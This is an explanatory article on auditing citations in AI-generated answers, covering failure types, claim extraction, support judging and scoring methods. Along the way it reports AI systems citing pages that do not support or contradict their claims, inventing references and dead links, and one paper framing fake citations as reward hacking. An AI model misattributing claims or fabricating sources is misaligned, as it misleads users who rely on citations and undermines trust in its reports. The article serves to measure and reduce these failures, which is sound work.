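# Incorrect and misleading citations in AI-generated answers: the kinds of failure and how to measure them

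## What a citation promises and the ways it can fail

Grounded question answering means answering a question from supplied or retrieved documents and citing them. Search engines now do this for the public, and companies do it with their own policies, manuals and contracts. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above ordinary search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put their audience at 2.5 billion people a month and note that readers rarely check a summary against its sources. A wrong citation can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Finding it takes an audit, in which someone collects a set of answers and compares them with the pages they cite.

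### How an answer gets its citations

Google's developer documentation for its search tool describes the usual steps. The model processes the user's prompt and determines whether a search would help. If so, it generates one or more queries, runs them, processes the results and writes an answer. Google says the answer comes back with two lists. One gives the address and title of each web page. The other matches stretches of the answer, marked by their start and end positions, to one or more of those pages. A developer uses these matches to add the numbers or links that readers see. Each link leads to a page, where the reader still has to find the relevant passage.

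Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish models that cite while they write from systems that finish the answer first and then search for documents to cite. In the second kind, a citation cannot record where a sentence came from, because the sentence was written before the search.

Many retrieval systems turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that this closeness reflects topic. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom returns papers that mention both, whether they found that the treatment works, found that it doesn't, or studied something else. It is therefore easier to retrieve a page on the right subject than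 one that supports the claim.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) calls the citation marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that a reader who follows it will find where the sentence came from. Most readers probably also expect the page to support the sentence, to be current, and to come from someone in a position to know. The two standard scores, defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), measure only support. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support whose citations together fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

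### True, supported, used

Here, a claim is one statement in an answer that can be true or false and that an auditor can check separately. The cited source is the document or web page a citation points to. A claim is supported when all of its content appears in the cited source or follows from it. It is partially supported when the source supports only part of it or a weaker version of it, and unsupported when the source contradicts it or doesn't address it.

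None of these definitions mentions truth. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife. The claim is true, but the cited page doesn't support it. A claim can also be false but supported, when the answer repeats an error from the page it cites. Even a supporting citation doesn't show that the model used the source, because a model can answer from its training and add a fitting page afterwards. Whether it used the source matters mostly for tracing a failure to its cause.

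Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the accuracy of Google's AI overviews and how well their citations supported them. In September 2026, they put 3,611 health questions to Google, used a classifier (a small model trained for the purpose) to decide whether the cited pages backed each statement, and had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. However, the classifier agreed with human coders on only 81 of 100 statements, and noise of that size can hide a modest correlation. Even so, support rates and accuracy rates should not be treated as interchangeable.

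The field's terms make it easy to confuse whether a source supports a claim with whether the claim is true. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports the "factual accuracy" of citations, but its test compares each claim with the cited page, so it measures support. "Faithfulness" is even more confusing because some researchers use it to mean that the source supports the answer, while Wallat and colleagues also require that the model relied on the source.

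### An invented example

In this invented example, an employee asks their employer's AI assistant about parental leave, and it replies with six claims, each with a citation.

| Claim in the answer | Cited source | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parents get 12 weeks' leave | 2024 leave policy | The policy says 12 weeks, but the 2026 policy has replaced it | Wrong version |
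| 2. All staff qualify | 2026 leave policy | The policy requires a year's service | Partially supported |
| 3. Leave is at full pay | Payroll guide | The guide is silent on pay during leave | Unsupported |
| 4. Parents can split the leave | Staff forum post | The post says so, but a forum post cannot settle what the employer allows | Weak source |
| 5. Parents must give 30 days' notice | Payroll guide | The guide says 30 days; an agreement also in force says 60 | One-sided |
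| 6. Parents apply through the HR portal | 2026 leave policy | The policy says so | Sound |

The same answer can score anywhere from six out of six to one out of six, depending on how far the audit goes. All six claims have a citation and all the pages open, so an audit that only tested links would give full marks. The cited pages support four of the claims. Rejecting the claim that rests on the old policy leaves three, and rejecting the one that rests on the forum post leaves two. An auditor who knows about the agreement would accept only the HR portal claim.

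### The failures in order

The first kind of failure is a missing citation. In the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. There were no citations at all in 6.4% of the overviews for low-risk questions and 17.6% of those for high-risk ones. An audit that starts from the citations misses such claims. In *LegalCiteTrust*, a test of Chinese legal research reports by Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), the trust score covers only the citations a report contains, and a report with none gets the maximum. The researchers therefore score the supply of legal evidence separately. Of the seven systems they compared, the legal product Farui had the highest trust score, 0.91, and by far the lowest evidence score, 0.03.

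A citation may give a web address that doesn't open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) divides these dead addresses into stale ones, which have a copy in the Wayback Machine (a public archive of web pages), and hallucinated ones, which have no archived copy and probably never existed. Across ten models and research agents, 5–18% of addresses failed to open and 3–13% looked hallucinated. A dead address looks like a live one until someone clicks it, so it passes any check that only counts citations. Those models are now old, and the problem is easy to reduce. When the researchers gave three models a link-checking tool, confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

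A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports, then checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the topic of the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. For GPT-5.4, all the links opened and 93.7% of the pages were on topic, but only 47.7% of the citations passed the factual check. The other leading models scored between 39% and 77% on that check. It counts uncertain verdicts as failures, so true support may be somewhat higher, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. One would expect such a drop when pages are retrieved by topic.

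Cited pages seem to omit claims more often than they contradict them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split overviews for trending searches into 98,020 claims and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%. The other 7.0% did not appear in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve, though a person with a browser might have found a few of them. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 43.3% of cited statements in their health overviews lacked support. The two teams asked different questions, divided the answers differently and used different judges (a judge is the person or model that decides whether a source supports a claim), so the gap between their figures doesn't measure how much worse health answers are. In one of the health cases, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head,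 and the overview told the parent to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

A citation is misplaced when its source does not support the claim but another source cited in the same answer does. The third claim in the invented answer would have a misplaced citation if the 2026 leave policy did promise full pay. A reader who clicks the citation still won't find support for the claim, but the mistake is easier to fix.

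In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer after its chatbot gave an answer that contradicted the page it linked to. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's own page, which said the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link in its defence. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of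 its website against another, and awarded Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave no information about what sort of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model, but readers could still take the link as a citation.

Partial support is harder to see because the page discusses the claim. In the invented answer, the 2026 policy says that staff qualify for leave, and a hurried reader may stop before the sentence about a year's service. Li and colleagues describe the legal equivalent, a report that cites a real rule but omits the condition that limits it. The failure is common. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical research questions, includes an audit of citations whose identifiers lead to real papers. For DeepSeek-V4, the cited paper fully supported the claim in 41.2% of cases, partially supported it in 45.8% and did not support it in 13.1%. The judges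 were language models that read only titles and abstracts, so the full text may have fully supported some of the claims they marked as partially supported.

An auditor can check for the failures described so far using only the claim and the cited page. Outside knowledge is needed to check that the source is the version in force, meaning the version of a policy, law or guideline that applies at the date and in the setting the question concerns. The 2024 leave policy fully supports "12 weeks", so a judge who sees only the claim and the policy, and is asked only about support, should pass it. To catch the error, someone has to know that a 2026 policy exists. The citation is wrong even if the new policy keeps the 12 weeks, because a reader who relies on the old document for this will rely on it for other things.

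Source suitability is whether a source of this type is good enough for this claim in this field. A forum post from last week may be up to date and state the claim word for word, but still be a colleague's guess. Suitability depends on the claim, so the same post could be good enough as evidence that staff find the policy confusing. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of the support they gave, so a high support rate does not show that the sources are credible, or vice versa.

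The last failure is a one-sided answer, which states and cites one position in a documented conflict and omits the others, though each individual citation is sound. A documented conflict is a disagreement on the point asked about that an auditor can show from identifiable sources. The payroll guide is in force, is a reasonable place to look up notice periods, and gives the period as 30 days, but the answer omits a conflicting agreement. The auditor can't detect this omission from the payroll guide alone and has to look for documents the assistant did not cite.

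### Where the lists of failures came from

People classified citation errors long before language models made any. Medical researchers have checked for decades whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them, and have often found that they do not. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2015 systematic review by Jergas that put the total error rate at 25.4%, with about half of the errors major. Individual studies reported rates from 6.7% to over 80%.

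Liu, Zhou and colleagues defined nine kinds of citation error. Two researchers each distorted 20 correct citations and compared their changes. They then adjusted the categories using an earlier list based on real mistakes in biomedical papers and another from a shared task on detecting AI hallucinations. The categories include altered numbers, swapped names, over-generalisation, partial evidence and no evidence, plus one for errors that fit nowhere else. The team found published examples of every kind except that last one. Their dataset of 1,453 citations consists largely of errors that people made on purpose, so its proportions don't show which errors are frequent.

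All nine kinds concern the fit between a sentence and a passage. Users complained about sources and balance. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), from Salesforce and Pennsylvania State University, observed 21 people with technical expertise using answer engines, their term for search tools that write cited summaries. Seven people each used YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity. In 90-minute sessions, they asked both the answer engine and Google's ordinary search technical questions from their own fields, then debate questions, thinking aloud as they read. The researchers coded the transcripts and identified 16 limitations, four each for the answer text, the citations, the sources and the interface.

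In the 2024 preprint *Search Engines in an AI Era*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, all 21 participants raised citations that did not match their sources, 18 raised missing citations, 19 complained that answers to loaded questions lacked other viewpoints, and 12 distrusted the kinds of source used. One participant said of a claim, "the statement is true; it's valid", but could not find it in the cited page. These figures count people who noticed a problem, and the researchers had recruited experts so that they would notice. The figures show that the failures exist and that informed readers mind them, but not how often they occur, which has to be measured separately. Several of the same researchers later turned the complaints into eight automated scores in *DeepTRACE* (2025), by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues.

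Neither the nine kinds of error nor the 16 limitations include citing a superseded document. One participant objected that a citation was outdated because it dealt with Windows 10, and the researchers classified the remark as distrust of source types. That classification may be good enough for software tips. But an outdated leave policy or statute comes from the right publisher, so a check of source types would miss it.

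## Collecting the answers, the cited pages and the claims to check

To measure how often citations fail, an auditor needs questions, preferably ones that people have actually asked. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. A company that audits its own assistant can draw a random sample of questions from the assistant's logs.

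The choice of questions can change the result. Xu and colleagues searched for topics trending on Google, so sport made up about half of their 55,393 queries and obscure questions hardly appeared. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from a test for health chatbots. The median question had 31 words, which is long for a Google search. Of the overviews they collected, 9.4% had no citations, but the share was 5.8% for single questions of 44 words or fewer. Among these shorter questions, the gap between high-risk and low-risk questions also shrank from 11 percentage points to 3, so length probably explains much of the apparent effect of risk.

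### Fixing the date and settings

Companies often offer the same model through a chat page and through an API, which lets other software use the model. APIs are convenient for auditors, but most people use the chat page. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two routes for seven systems on nine benchmarks. Every system had lower average accuracy through the chat page, with a mean gap of 3.4%. The systems also ranked differently, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. The benchmarks didn't test citations, but there is little reason to expect citations to vary less between the two routes.

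A gap between API and web results can also appear without notice. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how models validate pseudo-science, reports scores for Grok 4.1 Fast through both. In November 2025, the scores were close, at 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. By February 2026, the API score was 75.0, but 13 of 15 web runs scored zero.

An auditor should therefore use the same route as users and record the date, model name, language, location and search settings. Xu and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile for every query so earlier searches couldn't influence the answer. They sent all queries from Virginia and limited their findings to the United States.

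### Saving the answer and its pages

An auditor should save the whole answer the first time, with its citation markers in place and the address behind each one, because repeating the query later will probably produce a different answer. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for queries that trended on more than one date, the text was identical in 0.06% of the comparisons and the set of cited addresses in 0.24%. Some of the text may be hidden. Xu's software had to click "Show more" to see the full overview.

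Researchers need to save the cited pages when they collect the answers. Xu's software sometimes fetched the pages hours or days after Google had written the overview. In the climate category, where most of the questions were about the weather, only 48.2% of claims matched the cited pages, against 76.9% or more in every other category. Forecasts had changed in the meantime, so Google may have reported many of the original forecasts correctly.

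Some pages are hard to save. Agnoli and colleagues tried up to six methods for each page, starting with a direct request and ending with the Wayback Machine. An archived copy may come from a different date, so the auditor should record when the archive made it. It also helps to keep the whole page as well as the article text, because text-extraction software tends to strip out bylines, review dates and footers, which the auditor will need later to judge the source and its version. Saved pages also let other people repeat the analysis. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) comes with a fixed snapshot of its data, so anyone can recompute the scores without querying the AI systems again.

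### What counts as one claim

The auditor then divides each answer into units to check. Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet as one statement, because Google attaches its citations to those blocks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked each sentence separately when they tested 14 models on questions about clinical guidelines in *Verifiable by Construction*. Xu and colleagues used atomic claims, each stating a single fact.

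In one overview that Xu and colleagues collected, a sentence about the 2026 NFL draft lists four television channels (ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes) and two streaming services, which makes six facts. Suppose that this sentence shares a bullet with another sentence that states one fact, and that the cited page supports every fact except the one about NFL Network.

| Unit | Rule for counting it as supported | Units | Supported | Rate |
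|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | At least half of its sentences pass | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | The page supports all of it | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Atomic claim | The page supports it | 7 | 6 | 86% |

The rule for bullets is the one Agnoli and colleagues used. Every row uses the same answer and page, so support rates from audits with different units aren't comparable.

Counting sentences penalises models that write long ones. In Zhang's test, models had to quote the guidelines to support each claim. The quotes fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's claim sentences with fewer than 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 or more. About half of its sentences were in the longer group. Counting atomic claims instead mostly avoids this problem, but a list of six broadcasters then counts six times as much as a single drug dose.

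Atomic claims seem the best unit for judging support, provided the auditor also records which sentence and answer each one came from. The auditor can then report how many answers contain an error. In Xu's study, 11.0% of claims were unsupported, and 58.1% of the overviews that the researchers could check contained at least one.

The size of the cited passage can also change which model scores best. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), Llama-8B scored 0.536 for attribution when models had to cite single sentences, ahead of Llama-70B at 0.398 and GPT-120B at 0.393. With larger passages, the two bigger models scored 0.677 and 0.694, ahead of Llama-8B at 0.547.

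### Extracting the claims

Large audits use a language model to extract claims. Xu and colleagues told theirs to split compound sentences, replace pronouns with names, and leave out headings, opinions, repetitions, advice and instructions. Leaving out advice and instructions may suit sports news, but an audit of health answers or company policies should keep instructions as claims because readers may act on them. For example, a parent may follow the instruction "keep the child awake".

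To test the extraction, two people checked all 1,379 claims from 100 randomly chosen overviews and looked for facts that the model had missed. They found 24 faulty claims, so precision (the share of extracted claims that were sound) was 98.3%. None was invented, but twelve made no sense on their own, eight were about a source instead of the world, and four combined several facts. The model missed 273 facts, spread across 62 of the 100 overviews, so recall (the share of the facts in the overviews that it extracted) was 83.2%. Neither precision nor recall here measures citations.

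In the NFL sentence, the model missed ESPN. If it had missed NFL Network instead, the one unsupported claim in the invented case would have disappeared, and the answer would have scored 100%. If the cited pages support missed facts about as often as extracted ones, the overall rate hardly changes. Xu's 11.0% would fall to about 9% if the pages supported all of the missed facts, and rise to about 26% if they supported none. The true rate is probably much nearer to 11%, but an auditor can narrow the range by having someone compare a sample of answers with their lists of claims.

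### Pairing claims with citations

A citation marker at the end of a paragraph could apply to the last sentence or to the whole paragraph. Google's search tool for developers avoids this ambiguity by giving the start and end of the text that each citation covers. For other systems, the auditor needs a rule for deciding which sentences a marker covers.

Zhang and colleagues remove the citation markers before splitting the text into sentences, but record their positions. In their main analysis, a citation covers only the nearest claim sentence before it. Under this rule, 49.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims had a citation. The figure rose to 83.5% when each citation could cover up to three preceding claim sentences, but none before the previous citation. The model sometimes put all its citations at the end of an answer. For 11 of the 14 models, even a five-sentence limit changed the figure by less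 than three percentage points, so the rule matters mainly for models that place citations in unusual ways.

The auditor must also decide which pages to compare with each claim. Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages cited for that claim. Xu and colleagues used every page cited anywhere in the overview, so their test didn't catch misplaced citations, which is another reason their support rate was higher. It's better to check a claim's own citations first and the others only if those fail, so that misplaced citations can be counted separately.

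### References that fail before anyone reads them

An auditor can identify some bad citations without judging whether the source supports the claim. An answer may cite a paper or court case that doesn't exist, often without a link. The auditor has to look up the title, authors and date, because an invented reference can include real details. Rao and colleagues describe an analysis by Ansari (2026) of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as references with some details corrupted.

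Rao and colleagues ran the largest test of web addresses described here. They took existing answers to 100 research questions from ten models and research agents, then asked three other models 2,177 expert-written questions from 32 fields.

Among the first ten systems, the share of dead addresses ranged from 5.4% for GPT-4.1 to 18.5% for Google's research agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question, and 13.3% of them were dead and had no archived copy. On this stricter measure, the rate was 10.7% for the two research agents together and 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. But the rate for OpenAI's agent was only 3.5%, so the difference came from Google's agent and may not apply to research agents in general. In the larger set of questions, the share of dead addresses was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

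The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so some of the dead addresses without a copy may have belonged to real pages. An auditor can safely report that these links are dead, but should be more careful about saying that the model made them up.

A link can also open but lead to the wrong page. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. The testers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly,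 with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

These figures are out of date, the testers ran each query only once, and few people use a search tool to identify an excerpt. But the kinds of error they found are still worth checking for. Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's home page, which opens and so would pass a link test. Other tools linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News. A copy may support the claim word for word, so the auditor should count it as support and question it as a source later.

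A dead or invented reference should count as a failed citation and have its own label, so that readers can see how many failures were of this kind. A link to the wrong article can go to the judge like any other page.

### Pages that will not open

A person may be able to read a page that the auditor's software can't open, because many sites block automated visitors, usually with the error code 403. Rao and colleagues used a software-controlled browser to revisit 600 addresses whose status was unclear. They found that 32% opened normally and 57% belonged to working sites that blocked access, so 89% were not dead. Of the addresses that had returned a 403, 99.7% were not dead.

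Onweller and colleagues count blocked pages and timeouts as failed links, along with missing pages. How a study counts blocked pages can change which model looks better. Reddit, which limits automated checks, supplied 18.2% of the addresses that GPT-5.1 cited in Rao and colleagues' test. They treated these links as live after opening some by hand, which gave GPT-5.1 a rate of 8.5% dead addresses. That rate rises to 10.4% if the Reddit links are left out, and to 26.7% if they are all counted as dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited no Reddit pages, so its rate is 9.4% in all three cases. GPT-5.1 therefore has a lower rate than Claude only if the Reddit links are counted as live.

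The same choice affects support rates. Agnoli and colleagues could not read 11.7% of the cited pages. They put a statement in a separate class if at least one of its cited pages would not open and none of the readable ones supported it. This class held 2,618 statements. Their classifier labelled another 5,735 statements as supported and 6,440 as unsupported. These counts can be used to compare the treatments, before any correction for the classifier's mistakes.

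| Treatment of the 2,618 statements | Calculation | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 5,735 of 12,175 | 47.1% |
| Count them as failures | 5,735 of 14,793 | 38.8% |
| Assume that the unread pages support them | 8,353 of 14,793 | 56.5% |

Excluding unreadable pages probably makes the system's score too high, because a statement with one unreadable page stays in the count if another page supports it and drops out if none does. Exclusion also removes some kinds of source more than others. In Rao's test, the 403 errors came mostly from academic publishers. Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media pages, although these made up 14.2% of the cited addresses. If the missing pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

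It is most informative to put citations that could not be checked in a separate class and report the support rate with and without them. Before placing a citation there, the auditor should have someone try the page in an ordinary browser. Each entry also needs a reason, because a blocked page reflects the site and the auditor's software, while failure to reach a verdict after reading the page is some evidence about the citation itself. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge marked 2.74% of 6,852 citations "unverifiable", and its reasoning mentioned refused access in 23.9% of those cases.

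### Claims without a citation

Of the 24,060 statements that Agnoli and colleagues collected, 4,271 were headings or conversational remarks, which need no source. Another 4,996 were factual claims with no citation. The support rate was 47.1% for statements with citations, but it falls to 33.4% for all the factual statements the researchers could classify if uncited claims count as failures. An audit should give both rates, because a system could raise the first by citing less.

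Some audits include a search for evidence on uncited claims. ReportBench, a test of research agents described in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones against the web. This helps find false statements, but a page that the auditor finds should not count as a citation, because the reader of the answer still has no link to follow.

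## Judging whether the cited source supports the claim

After listing the claims and saving the cited pages, the auditor decides which claims the pages support. A page supports a claim if a careful reader, given only that page, would accept the claim as an accurate report of its contents. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls this property "attributable to identified sources" and gives judges a simple check. The judge puts "According to this source" in front of the claim and decides whether the resulting sentence is accurate.

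In one example, the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. It supports the claim because anyone can work out his age from those dates. A harder example is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, with a source that lists the running times of three films. The times add up to 558, but the reader has to know that these films are the whole trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions. Careful people may disagree about a case like this. A workable rule is to allow arithmetic and general knowledge, but not facts that most readers would have to look up.

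Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail any text that left out important context or changed even a small detail. They also hid the source at first and asked whether the text made sense without it, because people who can see the source tend to use it to work out what a vague sentence means. An auditor can guard against this by writing down what a sentence like "he was 25" means before opening the cited page.

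A model that acts as judge needs similar rules in its instructions. Zhang and colleagues told theirs to treat the quoted guideline as the only evidence and to use the user's question as context. For example, the claim doesn't have to repeat the patient's condition if the question already states it. One contradicted point is enough for a verdict of "contradicted", whatever else the quotation supports. When the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. This last rule lowers the support rate a little, so auditors who use it should mention it beside the result.

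### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang based the two standard scores on this test. As fractions, they are:

Citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need support

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

The researchers counted almost every statement about the world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic". The exceptions were remarks about the system itself and questions to the user.

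In this invented example, an assistant answers a question about expenses in five sentences with six citations.

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages support | Fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff can claim train fares | Travel policy | All of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Claims need a receipt and a manager's approval | Travel policy; approvals guide | The policy covers the receipt, the guide covers the approval | Yes | 2 of 2 |
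| 3. Finance pays within ten days | Finance guide; travel policy | The guide covers all of it, the policy none | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 4. Staff can claim for taxis and mileage | Travel policy | Taxis only | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5. Claims close in April | None | Nothing | No | None to count |

The citations fully support three of the five sentences, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count as supporting, so precision is 67%.

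The judge must read a sentence's cited pages together. Neither page cited for the second sentence, for example, supports all of it, but the two together do. Under Liu, Zhang and Liang's rule, a citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the citations together support the full statement and none of them does so alone. The travel policy also supports half of the fourth sentence, but its citation there does not count because no other page covers mileage. A judge who read each page separately would find the second sentence unsupported, and the answer would score 40% for recall and 33% for precision.

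Pages can be combined only if they describe the same thing. If the travel policy applied to the London office and the approvals guide to the Dublin office, the two together wouldn't establish a rule for either office.

An audit needs both precision and recall. A system can raise its precision by citing less, and one that attached every page it found to every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Some studies combine the two scores into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 63% in the expenses example. The separate scores are more useful for fixing the system.

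Liu, Zhang and Liang collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. Average citation recall was 51.5% and average citation precision was 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. These figures are too old to represent the current state of AI search.

The researchers also observed that engines with higher precision tended to get lower ratings for usefulness. With only four engines, the correlation means little, but the researchers found a plausible reason for it. Bing Chat, which had the highest precision, often copied or closely paraphrased its sources. When someone asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which its citations supported but which didn't answer the question.

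### Automatic scoring

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judge with an entailment model, which is trained to predict whether one text follows from another. The model returns 1 if the statement follows from the source and 0 if it doesn't.

For recall, their method joins all the passages cited for a statement and runs the model once. If the answer is 1, the method then checks each citation; otherwise, none of the statement's citations count. It marks a citation as irrelevant if the passage doesn't support the statement on its own and the remaining passages together do. In the expenses example, the finance guide supports the third sentence without the travel policy, so the citation to the travel policy is irrelevant. The second sentence needs both of its citations for support, so both count.

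This method can penalise a reasonable citation. *ALiiCE* (2024), an evaluation method that works with smaller units, describes a compound sentence that one source supports in full and a second source supports only in part. The second citation is useful for confirming that part, but Gao's rule counts it as irrelevant. Splitting the sentence into atomic claims solves the problem, because both sources then fully support the claim they share. *ALiiCE* also notes that joined passages can be too long for an entailment model, so some of the evidence may be cut off. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages, but an auditor working with full web pages has to find the relevant passages first or use a model that can read more text.

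The entailment model matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Its averages were closer to the human ones. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, recall was 74.7% by human verdicts and 75.3% by the model's, because mistakes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. An average can therefore be about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If the average is off by a consistent amount, the auditor has to estimate the model's errors and correct the rate.

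The automatic and human averages differed more when the researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. Average recall for the kept answers was 83.9% when the model judged it and 79.3% when people did. A company that uses a judge to filter its assistant's answers should use a different judge to audit them.

Many newer audits use a general language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight such judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The differences between them on factual support were not statistically significant, so a cheap model may be good enough. However, the reference answers came from a panel of six language models, so a mistake shared by most of the panel would count as correct.

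The panel disagreed more about whether a source was relevant (263 split decisions) than about whether it supported the claim (115). It split most often over sources that were on the right topic but contradicted the claim. For example, one claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited page defined it as an infinite sum. The page is relevant but doesn't support the claim, so the judge should assess relevance and support separately.

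### Judging citations by editing them

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is a poor stand-in for citation quality, partly because the usual scores ignore sources the system found but didn't cite. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the sentence, so the citation gets full marks, even though a physics book was available. Conversely, a citation that partly supports a sentence gets no credit for precision, even if no better source existed.

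They also object that some sentences don't need a citation, such as one that restates the question or calculates something from figures in the previous sentence. Finally, they consider a yes-or-no verdict too coarse when a sentence has several citations with different faults.

An alternative is to ask how an editor would improve the citations. In one study, annotators saw all the retrieved passages and could delete a citation because it was misleading, redundant or worse than another available source. They could also add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source or make the sentence more credible. They then rated the original citations from 1 to 5. Across 1,200 answers from four models, they left 67.8% of the citations unchanged. The most common edit was adding missing evidence, at 11.3%, followed by deleting a misleading citation, at 6.9%.

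The researchers then had GPT-4o propose the same edits and estimate the ratings. For individual statements, the results had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for the older entailment-based recall score. Part of that gain comes from the stronger model, because a recall score that used GPT-4o as its judge reached 0.61. The new method also has an advantage because the human raters followed the guidelines it is based on. When the researchers left out statements without citations, the new method's correlation fell to 0.47, so much of its success seems to come from recognising which sentences should have had a citation.

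The list of edits is useful because developers can see from each one what to change. The overall rating is less useful for an audit, since it combines how well the source supports the claim with how good the source is. Outsiders also can't apply the full method to most public search tools, which show only the sources they cite.

An auditor should not copy the way *CiteEval* treats facts that the model supplied from memory. If nothing in the retrieved passages supports a sentence, the method classes it as the model's own knowledge and leaves it unrated. As a result, a wholly unsupported sentence doesn't affect the score, although a half-supported one lowers it. If none of the pages Google retrieved mentioned keeping a child awake after a bump on the head, that instruction would go unrated. Only 3.1% of the statements in the dataset fell into this class, but they include the ones an audit most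 needs to find.

### Silent, contradicting and misplaced sources

The remedy for an unsupported citation depends on whether the source does not address the claim, contradicts it, or is the wrong one of several cited sources. The claim about full pay in the parental leave example can illustrate all three.

The payroll guide neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the claim might still be true. The remedy is to look for a source that supports it and to remove the claim if there isn't one. Sometimes the cited source is completely unrelated to the claim. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found a published sentence about organic materials in electronics that cited a paper on the mating behaviour of moths. A fault in the system that turns article identifiers into links had led thousands of unrelated studies to cite that paper. The remedy in that case was to correct the identifier.

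If the payroll guide listed leave at half pay, it would contradict the claim that leave is at full pay, and someone would have to correct the answer itself. Finding another page that listed full pay would not be enough, because the employee would still have two company documents that contradicted each other. A judge should therefore record whether a source contradicts the claim or doesn't address it, even though the claim counts as unsupported in both cases.

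If the 2026 leave policy provided for full pay, the citation would be misplaced, and the auditor could keep the claim and change the link to that policy. The auditor should first check that the originally cited source doesn't address the claim. If that source contradicted it, changing the link would hide a disagreement between the company's own documents.

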